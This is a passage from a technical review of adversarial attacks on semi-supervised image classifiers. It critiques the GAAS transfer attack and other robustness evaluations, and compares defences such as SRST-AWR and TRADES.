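Other details make the manuscript hard to rely on. With 500 labels, Mean Teacher's accuracy under FGSM was 68.26% at a budget of 0.1 in one experiment and 69.66% at 0.3 in the other. Clean accuracy was the same in both, so the larger budget should have reduced accuracy more.

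RUD-FGSM, the manuscript's new attack, adds a look-ahead to momentum FGSM and has a similar problem. The printed algorithm sets the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, which is 0.015, but the list of settings gives 0.8, more than the whole budget. The algorithm also does not clip the image back to within the budget. RUD-FGSM did the most damage to four of the five classifiers in the comparison and came fourth of six attacks against the other, FixMatch. A larger perturbation could explain at least part of its lead on those four.

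Current practice is stricter. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats a 2019 checklist under which researchers should adapt their attacks to the model, use several kinds of attack, and verify that the attacks have converged. Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with automatic convergence checks. Two are versions of PGD, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack works without gradients, so it can expose a classifier that merely obscures its gradients. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) uses AutoAttack and 20-step PGD, and reports the perturbation budget (8/255) and step size (1/255).

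### Do fewer labels make a classifier harder to fool?

Gyawali and colleagues provide an independent check, because they also attacked MixMatch on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and varied the number of labels. They call the resulting figures accuracy, but the figures rise with the budget and they treat lower ones as more robust, so they must be error rates. Converted to accuracy, the averages over five training runs are:

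| Labels | Clean | Budget 0.007 | Budget 0.07 | Drop at 0.007 | Drop at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 87.10% | 31.99% | 24.74% | 55 points | 62 points |
| 1,000 | 91.27% | 46.32% | 36.33% | 45 points | 55 points |
| 4,000 | 93.71% | 42.27% | 32.45% | 51 points | 61 points |

Here the classifier with 250 labels has the lowest adversarial accuracy and the largest drop, and the one with 1,000 labels does best. The drops with 250 and 4,000 labels differ by four points at the smaller budget and one at the larger, which is too little to mean much when the standard deviation between runs with 250 labels was 10 and 8 points respectively. Still, these results don't show the pattern Wang, Tu and colleagues reported, in which MixMatch lost 18 points with 250 labels and 63 with 4,000.

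Gyawali and colleagues attacked the unlabeled images that the classifier had trained on, while Wang, Tu and colleagues attacked a separate test set. The budgets probably differed too. If the largest budget in the manuscript was 1/255, the smaller budget in this study was nearly twice as large. With 4,000 labels, the classifier in this study kept more accuracy than the one in the manuscript (42% versus 29%), but with 250 labels it kept less (32% versus 71%). A difference in budget alone can't explain both gaps, because a larger budget should do more damage whatever the number of labels.

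The claim that fewer labels make a semi-supervised classifier more robust therefore rests on one unpublished manuscript, and the nearest comparable experiment doesn't reproduce it. It could still be true at very small perturbation budgets or for particular methods. Researchers could test this by training several classifiers at each label count, including the full label set, and measuring their accuracy under AutoAttack at several stated perturbation budgets from 1/255 upward.

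The same experiment shows that blending provides little robustness. Gyawali and colleagues added to MixMatch a penalty on the classifier's steepest nearby slope, because blending alone doesn't limit that slope. At a budget of 0.007, the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy by nine points with 250 labels, five with 1,000 and three with 4,000, but every classifier still lost at least 40 points.

FGSM probably makes all these classifiers look more robust than they are. Increasing the perturbation budget tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.07, lowered MixMatch's accuracy by only another 7 to 10 points, which suggests that a single-step attack uses the larger budget poorly.

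### Stronger attacks and newer evaluations

Ordinary semi-supervised classifiers lose nearly all their accuracy under stronger attacks. In *DAD++*, Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2023) tested undefended classifiers as a baseline for a defense. On CIFAR-10, both PGD and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0%, from 92.69% for FixMatch and 94.80% for FlexMatch. On SVHN, FixMatch fell from 94.52% to 0.96% under PGD and 0.01% under AutoAttack. A supervised ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 also fell from 93.36% to 0%.

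PGD follows gradients, so its success shows that FixMatch training doesn't in itself obscure them. But the results don't directly refute Wang, Tu and colleagues, because two classifiers can both have zero accuracy under a strong attack even if one would be much more accurate than the other under a perturbation of 1/255.

A larger comparison found a small advantage for semi-supervised training, but only under weaker attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) compared 13 semi-supervised ImageNet models with supervised counterparts. Its robustness score is the combined accuracy under FGSM and PGD divided by clean accuracy, so a score of 1 would mean the attacks did not reduce accuracy. The semi-supervised models averaged 0.20 and the supervised ones 0.13, a statistically significant difference. Under the stronger AutoAttack, both groups scored 0.04.

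Hesse and colleagues suggest that the semi-supervised models' larger training sets partly explain the advantage. At least one of these models was trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, as well as ImageNet. That is far more data than a trainer with 250 labels and 50,000 small images has. The semi-supervised models also seemed to cope worse with ordinary corruptions such as compression and contrast changes, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.58, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weak (p < 0.2).

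Another result from the same study casts doubt on the advantage. A supervised training recipe with 600 passes through the data raised the average FGSM and PGD score from 0.12 to 0.47, but the AutoAttack score only from 0.03 to 0.05. Adversarial training raised both, the first from 0.12 to 0.52 and the second from 0.04 to 0.68. Because the FGSM and PGD score can nearly quadruple with so little change under AutoAttack, a rise from 0.13 to 0.20 is weak evidence that pseudo-labels make a classifier robust. Hesse and colleagues object that AutoAttack is too strong for comparing ordinary models, because it leaves nearly all of them with less than 10% accuracy. The objection is fair, and an attacker limited to transfer would usually be weaker than AutoAttack.

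*C-Score* (2026) tests how robust semi-supervised classifiers are to contaminated training data. It compares FixMatch, FlexMatch and two other methods when house-number photographs from SVHN contaminate the unlabeled CIFAR-10 images. FlexMatch had the highest accuracy without contamination but lost accuracy as contamination increased. The comparison leaves the test images unchanged, so a classifier could do well on it and still fail on adversarial examples.

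### What white-box results imply for transfer

A white-box attacker could choose any perturbation that a transfer attacker with the same budget could send. The target's accuracy under the best possible white-box attack is therefore a lower bound on its accuracy under any such transfer attack. A particular white-box attack may miss the best perturbation, so FixMatch's 73.85% accuracy under FGSM doesn't guarantee that a transfer attack would do less damage. The PGD and AutoAttack results in *DAD++* put the lower bound at zero, so a transfer attack at the same budget could leave the target's accuracy almost unchanged or reduce it to zero, depending on the substitute.

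White-box results at small budgets may be more informative. For two supervised networks with different designs, the linear estimate was that a transfer attack at 8/255 has about the same effect as a white-box attack at a little over 1/255. If Wang, Tu and colleagues did use a scale from 0 to 255, their largest budget is nearly the same as that white-box budget, and an effect of label count at that size could matter for transfer even though stronger attacks hide it. But changing the number of labels can also change how well the substitute's gradients align with the target's, particularly if the attacker trains on the same labels. A target with 250 labels might be less sensitive to small changes but easier to imitate, and white-box attacks can't measure how easy it is to imitate.

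## Accuracy drops measured on semi-supervised classifiers

In *Exploring Public Data Vulnerabilities in Semi-Supervised Learning Models through Gray-box Adversarial Attack*, Jo, Kim and Suh (2024) tested how easily semi-supervised classifiers can be imitated. Their attack, GAAS (Gray-box Adversarial Attack on Semi-supervised learning), trains a substitute on the target's own labeled images and uses it to attack the target. It removed nearly all the accuracy of one simple classifier and less than half the accuracy of four better ones. When the substitute's network differed from the target's, the reported declines were only 6% to 35%.

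### How GAAS works

Jo, Kim and Suh describe their target as a two-stage semi-supervised classifier, in which an auxiliary model supplies the pseudo-labels. The attacker trains a substitute on the target's labeled images with ordinary supervised learning, uses the substitute and the true labels of test images to alter those images, and sends the results to the final classifier. The attacker does not query the target beforehand or use unlabeled images, so only the target's training uses pseudo-labels.

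The targets were trained with 10,000 labels on CIFAR-100 (100 per class), 4,000 on CIFAR-10 (400 per class) and 1,000 on SVHN (100 per class). The substitute was a WRN-28-8, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and eight times the basic width. Jo, Kim and Suh also used a WRN-28-8 as the auxiliary model, and Sohn and colleagues used one for FixMatch on CIFAR-100, so the substitute and the target probably had the same architecture.

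Jo, Kim and Suh crafted the adversarial examples with FGSM, BIM, and PGD, running PGD for 10 and 100 steps (PGD-10 and PGD-100). PGD had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. They state no budget for FGSM or BIM.

The article lists 10,000 of the 60,000 CIFAR-100 images as training data and the other 50,000 as test data, whereas the standard split is 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Taken literally, this leaves no unlabeled images to learn from, unless the trainer used the test images. More likely, 10,000 of the usual 50,000 training images had labels. The article's defense experiments support this reading, because they combine 10,000 labeled CIFAR-100 images with unlabeled ones.

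### Results on five kinds of target

In their main experiment, Jo, Kim and Suh attacked five kinds of classifier on CIFAR-100: Pseudo-Label, ReMixMatch, FixMatch, FlexMatch and SimMatch. Pseudo-Label, a simple method from 2013, trains on the classes a model predicts for the unlabeled images. ReMixMatch is a successor to MixMatch. They also list Mean Teacher as a target but give no results for it. The table shows each target's accuracy in percent, and the last column is for an attacker who runs FGSM on the target itself.

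| Target | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | White-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Label | 63.50 | 12.92 | 3.52 | 3.49 | 2.57 | 8.78 |
| FixMatch | 77.25 | 44.94 | 46.74 | 47.60 | 44.36 | 23.28 |
| FlexMatch | 78.08 | 46.15 | 46.24 | 47.12 | 43.79 | 20.22 |
| ReMixMatch | 78.19 | 46.15 | 46.63 | 46.94 | 43.14 | 27.33 |
| SimMatch | 79.24 | 50.07 | 52.94 | 53.93 | 51.55 | 39.33 |

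The Pseudo-Label classifier lost 51 to 61 points of accuracy, depending on the crafting method. With PGD-100, it did little better than random guessing, which would get 1% of the images right. The other four classifiers lost 25 to 35 points and still classified at least 43% of the altered images correctly.

Jo, Kim and Suh claim to reduce accuracy by up to 95%. On CIFAR-100, this figure is a relative drop and matches only the result for the Pseudo-Label target. Among the other four targets, the largest relative drop was 45%, for ReMixMatch under PGD-100. The results for these four are a more useful guide because someone choosing a semi-supervised method today would be more likely to pick one of them.

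The white-box column helps explain the gap between Pseudo-Label and FixMatch. With full access, FGSM lowered the Pseudo-Label classifier's accuracy by 55 points and FixMatch's by 54, so the two were about equally sensitive to a single step. When the attacker computed the step on the substitute, accuracy fell by 51 points for Pseudo-Label but only 32 for FixMatch. The transferred attack therefore kept 92% of its white-box effect on Pseudo-Label and 60% on FixMatch. If both versions of FGSM had the same budget, the substitute must have imitated the Pseudo-Label classifier much better.

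That would make sense if the auxiliary model labeled all the unlabeled images before the final classifier started training. The auxiliary model's mistakes would then enter the target's training set, and a substitute trained on the same 10,000 labels would probably make many of the same mistakes. FixMatch revises its pseudo-labels as it improves, and it learns to recognize heavily distorted images, so its final classifier probably differs more from one trained only on the labeled images. Jo, Kim and Suh did not compare the models' errors, so this explanation is untested.

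SimMatch kept the most accuracy under transfer, but it also lost the least under white-box FGSM, at 40 points. Transferred FGSM caused a drop 73% as large, a higher ratio than against FixMatch. SimMatch's advantage therefore seems to come from lower sensitivity to FGSM rather than from being harder to imitate. A stronger white-box attack might lower its accuracy more than FGSM did.

The crafting methods also ranked differently across the targets. PGD-10 lowered the Pseudo-Label classifier's accuracy by nine points more than FGSM did, but lowered the other four classifiers' accuracy by one to four points less. Overfitting to the substitute could explain this if the substitute copied the Pseudo-Label classifier more closely than it copied the others. But overfitting can't fully explain it, because PGD with 100 steps lowered accuracy more than PGD-10 on every target.

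### Three datasets

Jo, Kim and Suh report reductions of 68% to 98% across three datasets, again for the Pseudo-Label target. These are relative drops. The 68% comes from FGSM on SVHN, where accuracy fell from 90.34% to 28.52%, and the 98% from PGD-100 on CIFAR-10, where it fell from 86.17% to 1.84%. In percentage points, the drops ranged from 51 to 84:

| Dataset | Labels | Clean | FGSM | PGD-100 | Drop in points | Relative drop |
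|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 63.50% | 12.92% | 2.73% | 51–61 | 80–96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 86.17% | 23.72% | 1.84% | 62–84 | 72–98% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 90.34% | 28.52% | 13.24% | 62–77 | 68–85% |

Which result looks weakest depends on whether the drop is measured in relative terms or in percentage points. FGSM on SVHN caused the smallest relative drop, but it lowered accuracy by 11 points more than FGSM on CIFAR-100 did, because the SVHN classifier started with higher accuracy.

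The SVHN classifier kept the most accuracy under the iterative attacks, at 13% to 15%. The attacker had the fewest labels for SVHN, which may have made the substitute worse, but house numbers may also be harder to disguise than animals and vehicles. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the dataset and the number of labels changed together.

The abstract's claim that the attack needs only minimal access to labeled data has the same problem. Jo, Kim and Suh compare different numbers of labels only for object detectors and for models that label every pixel. Their classification experiments use one fixed number of labels per dataset, never fewer than 1,000. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch with as few as one label per class, which is a far harder starting point for a substitute trained only on labeled images.

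### When the attacker has a private model

These large drops may depend on more than shared labels. Jo, Kim and Suh distinguish an attacker who has the trainer's pretrained model from one who shares only the labeled data. They call the latter "our scenario" but test it in a separate experiment, where the attacker has a private model instead of the publicly available auxiliary model. This wording implies that the attacker had the auxiliary model in the main experiments. If so, the attacker had the network that labeled most of the target's training data, and perhaps the weights from which the target's training started.

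For the private models, Jo, Kim and Suh varied the training settings and used three architectures: WRN-28-8, ResNet50, and ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. In one pairing, they crafted adversarial examples on a ViT and used them against a target whose auxiliary model was a WRN-28-8. Accuracy fell by 6% to 35%, depending on the models and the method used to craft the examples.

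The article doesn't state whether the declines of 6% to 35% are relative or in percentage points. They are probably relative, because the article's other ranges are, including 39% to 66% for models that label every pixel and 50% to 91% for object detectors. For a target with the Pseudo-Label classifier's clean accuracy of 63.50%, relative declines of 6% and 35% would be drops of about 4 and 22 points, leaving an accuracy between 41% and 60%. If the figures are in points, the remaining accuracy would be between 28% and 58%.

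Both readings are far from the 3% to 13% accuracy that the same classifier kept in the main experiment. Even on the more generous reading, the most damaging private substitute would have done less damage than FGSM did with the original substitute. Jo, Kim and Suh don't name the target in the private-model experiment, and the contrast would be weaker if it was a different classifier. The original substitute lowered the accuracy of the four newer classifiers by only 25 to 35 points, so a private substitute that lowered the accuracy of one of them by 35 points would have matched it.

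The smallest accuracy drops may not reflect transfer at all. In the shared-encoder experiment on CIFAR-10, random noise with a budget of 8/255 raised the target's error by 22 points, though that target had an unusual construction and may have been especially sensitive to noise. A drop of four or six points therefore needs a noise baseline. GAAS doesn't have one, so its weakest private attacks might have done no better than random changes of the same size.

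The private-model result is more relevant to most real attackers. They may find the target's labeled images in a public collection, but they are less likely to know its architecture or training settings, and a trainer can keep the auxiliary model private. An attacker who shares only the labeled images with the target would then lower its accuracy by between a few points and 35 points, if the target is like those in the experiment.

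### Wider substitutes

Another experiment makes it harder to attribute the difference to the auxiliary model alone. Jo, Kim and Suh attacked the CIFAR-100 Pseudo-Label classifier with four Wide ResNets. They say the experiment varies depth, but all four networks have 28 layers, and the last number in each name is the width. The table shows the target's accuracy in percent, which was 63.50 before the attack.

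| Substitute | FGSM | BIM | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2 | 13.83 | 7.94 | 8.35 | 6.47 |
| WRN-28-4 | 13.27 | 4.82 | 4.98 | 3.87 |
| WRN-28-6 | 12.92 | 3.67 | 3.71 | 2.97 |
| WRN-28-8 | 11.08 | 3.52 | 3.41 | 2.73 |

The target's auxiliary model was a WRN-28-8, so the three narrower networks can't have been copies of it. The narrowest has about a sixteenth as many weights, but PGD-100 attacks using it lowered the target's accuracy by 57 points. An attacker therefore doesn't need the auxiliary model's exact weights to cause a very large drop.

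Architecture may explain more of the gap. All four substitutes are from the same family as the auxiliary model, while ResNet50 and ViT have quite different designs. But in the earlier comparison of supervised CIFAR-10 networks, using a different architecture left the target with only 11 to 19 more points of accuracy at 8/255. A drop of 57 points would have to shrink by at least 22 points to fit the private-model range, and by about 35 if that range is relative. The private models may also have been poor classifiers, since 10,000 small images are few for training a large transformer from scratch. Jo, Kim and Suh do not report the substitutes' accuracies or whether the private models had any other pretraining, so the cause is unclear.

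Using the widest substitute network instead of the narrowest lowered the target's accuracy by another three to five percentage points. For the iterative methods, about 70% of that drop came from the first doubling of width. The effect was modest in absolute terms, but there was little accuracy left to remove. Under PGD-100, the target's accuracy fell by more than half, from 6.47% with the narrowest network to 2.73% with the widest.

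Jo, Kim and Suh attribute the improvement to more accurate pseudo-labels from the larger substitutes, but this doesn't fit the attack they describe. The substitute learns from human labels, and the attacker uses the true labels to craft adversarial examples. The pseudo-labels in the target's training come from the auxiliary model, which had the same architecture throughout, so making the substitute wider shouldn't change them.

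A wider network may have more useful gradients because it classifies better. Each increase in width also brings its architecture closer to the auxiliary model's, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of greater accuracy. Testing a WRN-28-10 substitute would help, since it would be larger than the auxiliary model but no longer match it. Separating the effects would also require the accuracies of all the substitutes.

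### The comparison with a white-box attack

In Jo, Kim and Suh's experiments, white-box FGSM reduced accuracy more than every transferred attack on four of the five targets. Even the best transferred attack left those four with 11 to 24 points more accuracy than white-box FGSM did. For these targets, the results contradict the paper's conclusion that GAAS does damage similar to a white-box attack.

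The transferred BIM and PGD attacks reduced the Pseudo-Label classifier's accuracy more than white-box FGSM did, which mainly shows that FGSM is a weak baseline. An attacker with full access isn't limited to one step and could run PGD-100 on the target itself. At an equal budget, such an attacker could also submit the images that GAAS made on its substitute. The best white-box attack would therefore leave the target with at most 2.57% accuracy, rather than the 8.78% in the table.

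Stronger attacks would probably widen the gap for the other targets. Nayak and colleagues reduced FixMatch and FlexMatch to zero accuracy on CIFAR-10 with white-box PGD. If the same attack does this on CIFAR-100, which seems likely because the task is harder, FixMatch would lose 77 points. The best version of GAAS lowered its accuracy by 33 points, or 43% of that.

Jo, Kim and Suh used only FGSM, BIM and PGD against the classifiers, although they tried momentum FGSM on object detectors and on models that label every pixel. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) describes the success of such plain attacks as limited and points to later methods designed to transfer better, such as those that randomly transform the image during crafting. An attacker could add these methods to GAAS without knowing anything more about the target. The drops of 25 to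 35 points on the newer classifiers are therefore a poor estimate of the largest drop a transfer attack could cause.

### Missing comparisons

Jo, Kim and Suh argue that trainers expose their classifiers to attack by using public labeled data. To support this, they would need to show that the target's own labels help the attacker more than other labels from the same dataset, but they don't train a substitute on those other labels. Their measurement of gradient alignment doesn't show this either, because they replace the whole dataset.

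Other labels would probably work too, since *Transferability in Machine Learning* reports that adversarial examples often transfer between models with different training sets, as long as both models perform the same task. If an attacker collected and labeled 10,000 other photographs of the CIFAR-100 classes, and the resulting substitute lowered FixMatch's accuracy by 30 points instead of 33, the target's public labels would have contributed three points. The trainer would then gain little by keeping them private. A drop of only 10 points would support the article's warning. The measurements by Jo, Kim and Suh are compatible with either result.

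The gray-box assumption of shared training data is common in work on transfer attacks. According to *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, most earlier transfer studies gave the substitute the same training data as the target, which for a supervised target includes all the labels. The GAAS attacker has the target's labels but not necessarily its unlabeled images, so the attack assumes less access to training data than much of the literature does.

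The experiments also don't include a supervised target, so they can't show that semi-supervised training makes a classifier easier to attack. Transfer attacks often cause large accuracy drops in supervised classifiers too. In the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, examples made on an ordinary ResNet18 fooled other supervised architectures 81% of the time on average at 8/255, and reduced a second ResNet18 to 11.0% accuracy. GAAS with PGD-10 reduced its CIFAR-10 target to 2.72% accuracy, but the networks and their training differed too much for a fair comparison.

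The Pseudo-Label classifier lost almost twice as many points as FixMatch, which suggests that the training method matters a great deal. But the results on the five targets don't show whether either classifier is more vulnerable than a supervised one. Two supervised targets would help answer this. One could train only on the same 10,000 labeled CIFAR-100 images. If GAAS did more damage to this classifier than to FixMatch, learning from unlabeled images would have made the target harder to attack. The other could train on all 50,000 images with their true labels. Comparing it with FixMatch would show what difference the pseudo-labels make, since both classifiers would train on the same images.

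### Inconsistent figures

All three sets of results include the attack on the CIFAR-100 Pseudo-Label classifier with a WRN-28-8 substitute, but the figures differ. The target's accuracy under FGSM is 12.92% in two sets and 11.08% in the third, where 12.92% is the figure for the narrower WRN-28-6. If 11.08% were replaced with 12.92%, the advantage of the widest substitute over the narrowest under FGSM would shrink from 2.75 points to less than one. The iterative results differ by at most 0.16 points across the three sets, so the effect of width is more credible there.

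The FGSM figures for the two narrowest substitutes, 13.83 and 13.27, also appear side by side in the object-detection results, where they measure something else. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. Jo, Kim and Suh do not report how much results vary between training runs, so small differences are hard to judge. None of these problems comes close to explaining the difference between a 61-point drop and a 33-point drop.

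The printed formula for adversarial accuracy contains another apparent mistake. It counts how often the target's prediction on an altered image matches the substitute's prediction, instead of the true label. In a white-box attack, the substitute and the target are the same model, so the formula would always give 100%. The reported white-box figures range from 8.78% to 39.33%, so the actual calculation almost certainly used true labels.

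### Other transfer tests

No one seems to have replicated GAAS or published another transfer test on a semi-supervised image classifier, although a small test could easily go unnoticed in a paper on another subject. The other attacks on such classifiers, including those by Wang, Tu and colleagues and by Nayak and colleagues, use the target's own gradients. The newer paper *C-Score* examines contaminated training data.

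*Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) and *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) are also about training classifiers to resist attacks when labels are scarce. The second paper uses the same two-stage design as the GAAS target but trains the final classifier on adversarial examples. This classifier would make a good target for a substitute trained on the shared labels, because the attacker could reproduce the first stage exactly.

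SemiAdv has the most similar attacker, but Fan and colleagues tested it only on supervised targets. Its results can't be compared directly with those of GAAS. On CIFAR-10, SemiAdv had an average success rate of 84.26% after 1,600 queries. By the same definition, GAAS with PGD-100 had a success rate of 98.16% against the Pseudo-Label classifier without any queries. But the GAAS attacker had 4,000 labels and probably a substitute with the target's architecture. The 98.16% also includes the 13.83% of images that the target misclassified before the attack.

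The two approaches would be easy to combine. An attacker who has the shared labels could collect similar unlabeled images and train the substitute with FixMatch instead of supervised training alone. If the target also uses FixMatch, the substitute would learn from similar distortions and pseudo-labels, so it should imitate the target better than the WRN-28-8 in GAAS did. If it does, the accuracy drop should increase from 33 points toward the 54 that FGSM achieved with full access, or past 54 with an iterative method. If the drop stays near 33 points, the choice of unlabeled images or the randomness of training must matter more than the training method, and having the target's labels would help an attacker less than Jo, Kim and Suh suggest.

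## Defences for semi-supervised classifiers

Jo, Kim and Suh recommend adversarial training as a defence against GAAS. Other defences include training on other networks' adversarial examples, cleaning up suspicious images before classifying them, and keeping the labels and the model secret. Researchers have mostly tested these defences with white-box attacks, so how well they work against transfer attacks has to be inferred.

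### Adversarial training with pseudo-labels

Adversarial training solves two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ, within the budget, that most raises the loss L, usually with a few steps of PGD. The outer problem is to find weights θ that keep the loss low on the perturbed images. Training alternates between the two, so the classifier always learns from examples made for its current weights.

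In a semi-supervised classifier, most images have only a pseudo-label, which replaces y in both the inner and outer problems. Suppose an image of a cat has the pseudo-label "dog", and the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to cat, 0.4 to dog and 0.1 to fox. The inner attack pushes the image away from "dog" and probably toward "cat", the correct class. The outer step then trains the model to classify the altered image as a dog. If the attack lowers the dog probability from 0.4 to 0.2, the loss rises from 0.92 to 1.61, so the outer step pushes the model toward the wrong class more strongly than ordinary training would. The model also learns to repeat the mistake on every small variation of the image.

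TRADES, a supervised method, limits this problem by splitting the loss in two:

L(f(x), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

Here x′ is the altered image, and the KL divergence measures how far apart the model's class probabilities are for the clean and altered images. This penalty doesn't use labels, so a wrong pseudo-label affects only the first term. But if the model misclassifies the clean image, the penalty trains it to misclassify the altered one too.

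### From extra data to scarce labels

A classifier needs much more training data to resist adversarial examples than to do well on clean images. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues separately proposed using unlabeled images to meet that need. Yang, Kong and Kim's *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* describes both methods as having two stages, with a supervised teacher network as the auxiliary model and a student network as the final classifier. Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training (RST) uses the TRADES loss, which applies the pseudo-label to the clean image. Uesato and colleagues' UAT++ applies it to the altered image.

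Jo, Kim and Suh point out that this early work added unlabeled images to a labeled set that was already large enough for good clean accuracy. With few labels, the teacher makes more mistakes and the student learns them. Yang and colleagues found that both methods do badly in that case.

Jo, Kim and Suh adversarially trained the Pseudo-Label classifier on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels. They compared training on adversarial versions of the labeled images, the unlabeled images, and both. Using adversarial versions of only the unlabeled images gave the most robust classifier. This is surprising because the combined set includes the same unlabeled images, and the researchers don't explain it. The network may have memorized the altered versions of the 10,000 labeled images, or it may have learned the classes better when the images with reliable labels stayed unaltered.

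Robustness also increased with the auxiliary model's performance, as expected if wrong pseudo-labels cause the harm. As training continued, robustness declined, so Jo, Kim and Suh recommend early stopping, which means keeping the weights with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. Their formula measures this loss on unaltered images, a strange choice because a classifier can keep improving on those while becoming less robust. Measuring the loss on altered validation images would make more sense.

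The article presents these results as curves. Its text gives no values and doesn't name the attack used to measure robustness, so readers can't tell whether the defended classifier was tested against GAAS or how much of the 61-point drop caused by GAAS the defense would prevent. Jo, Kim and Suh also claim benefits for object detection and for labeling every pixel, but they describe defense experiments only on CIFAR-100.

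### SRST-AWR

Yang and colleagues designed their method, SRST-AWR, for scarce labels. The teacher is a FixMatch classifier, so it learns from the unlabeled images before it labels them. The student has the same architecture and trains on this loss:

L(f(x), y) + γ · KL(p_T(x) ‖ p(x)) + λ · w(x) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

The first term uses the labeled images, with slightly softened labels, and the other terms use the unlabeled images. The γ term trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities p_T, so an image with an ambiguous teacher prediction never gets a definite label. The λ term is the TRADES penalty multiplied by a per-image weight w(x).

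The weight comes from a simple observation about errors. A classifier's error under attack is its clean error plus the share of images that it classifies correctly until a perturbation changes its answer. A changed answer therefore adds an error only if the original answer was right. Nobody knows the right answer for an unlabeled image, so Yang and colleagues use the teacher's probabilities instead:

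w(x) = β · Σ p_T(c | x) · p(c | x) + (1 − β) · (1 − Σ p_T(c | x) · p(c | x′))

The sums run over the classes c, and β is 0.5 in the experiments. The weight is high when the student's prediction matches the teacher's on the clean image but differs from the teacher's on the altered one.

In an invented two-class example, the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. If the student gives "cat" 0.8 on the clean image and 0.3 on the altered one, the weight is 0.70. If the student instead gives "cat" 0.2 on the clean image and 0.6 on the altered one, the attack has moved it toward the probable right answer, and the full penalty would train it to keep its mistake. The weight in this case is 0.34, so the penalty counts about half as much. This works only if the teacher is right, because a confidently wrong teacher gives the highest weights to the student's errors.

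The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, averaged over three runs. MART is another supervised method.

| Method | Labels | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 50,000 | 85.96% | 54.29% | 50.84% |
| MART | 50,000 | 80.98% | 57.56% | 51.06% |
| TRADES | 50,000 | 83.90% | 54.74% | 51.72% |
| SRST-AWR | 6,000 | 86.06% | 54.69% | 51.88% |
| SRST-AWR | 4,000 | 84.56% | 54.41% | 51.72% |
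| SRST-AWR | 500 | 82.93% | 52.54% | 50.76% |
| RST | 4,000 | 79.77% | 49.31% | 46.69% |
| UAT++ | 4,000 | 79.84% | 49.61% | 46.53% |

With 8% of the labels, SRST-AWR matches TRADES under AutoAttack and does slightly better on clean images. A fairer comparison is with a model trained with the same weighted penalty on all 50,000 labels, which scored 87.01% on clean images and 51.97% under AutoAttack. The other 46,000 labels therefore added about 2.5 points of clean accuracy and almost no robustness.

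About half of SRST-AWR's advantage over RST comes from the better teacher. When Yang and colleagues gave RST a FixMatch teacher, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.69% to 49.32%. The weights matter most when labels are very scarce. With 500 labels, setting every weight to 1 lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.76% to 43.93%.

CIFAR-100 is much harder. With 4,000 labels, SRST-AWR had 54.25% clean accuracy and 25.58% under AutoAttack. With 2,000 labels, or 20 per class, the figures fell to 33.65% and 16.77%. The method seems to need few labels only on tasks where FixMatch also needs few.

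Yang and colleagues write in one place that they chose the final weights by accuracy under PGD on the test set, and in another that they used a validation set. If they used the test set, the results are somewhat inflated, and choosing the weights required 10,000 labels, more than the student had for training. In another comparison, the accuracies and standard errors for TRADES combined with a further technique are identical to those for SRST-AWR with 4,000 labels. The error is probably in the TRADES row, because the SRST-AWR figures are the same throughout the paper.

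*Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) aims to use less unlabeled data, because the unlabeled set is usually far larger than the labeled one and every image in it needs its own inner attack. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for using unlabeled images to raise robustness in general without examining how those images could help a network learn robust features. Its own method takes about 5.25 minutes per pass through CIFAR-10, so 200 passes, the number Yang and colleagues used, would take about 17.5 hours. Its PGD and AutoAttack tests attack the defended classifier directly.

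### Would adversarial training stop a transfer attack?

Yang and colleagues tested SRST-AWR only with PGD and AutoAttack, which both attack the defended classifier directly. The attacks were therefore adapted to the defense, and none of the examples came from a substitute model. The results still suggest that SRST-AWR would keep at least about 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against transferred examples with the same perturbation budget, if AutoAttack comes close to the best white-box attack.

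This reasoning requires a reliable white-box test. ARMOURED, an earlier semi-supervised defence that trains several networks together, kept 55.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD but only 35.24% under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to gradient masking (also called obscured gradients), so the PGD result would be a poor indicator of ARMOURED's accuracy under transfer attacks.

Whether adversarial training is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on the classifier it replaces. The CIFAR-10 Pseudo-Label classifier that GAAS attacked was also trained with 4,000 labels, and its accuracy was 86.17% on clean images and 1.84% under the strongest version of the attack. Replacing it with SRST-AWR would be well worthwhile, because accuracy would fall by less than two points on clean images and rise by about 50 points on altered ones.

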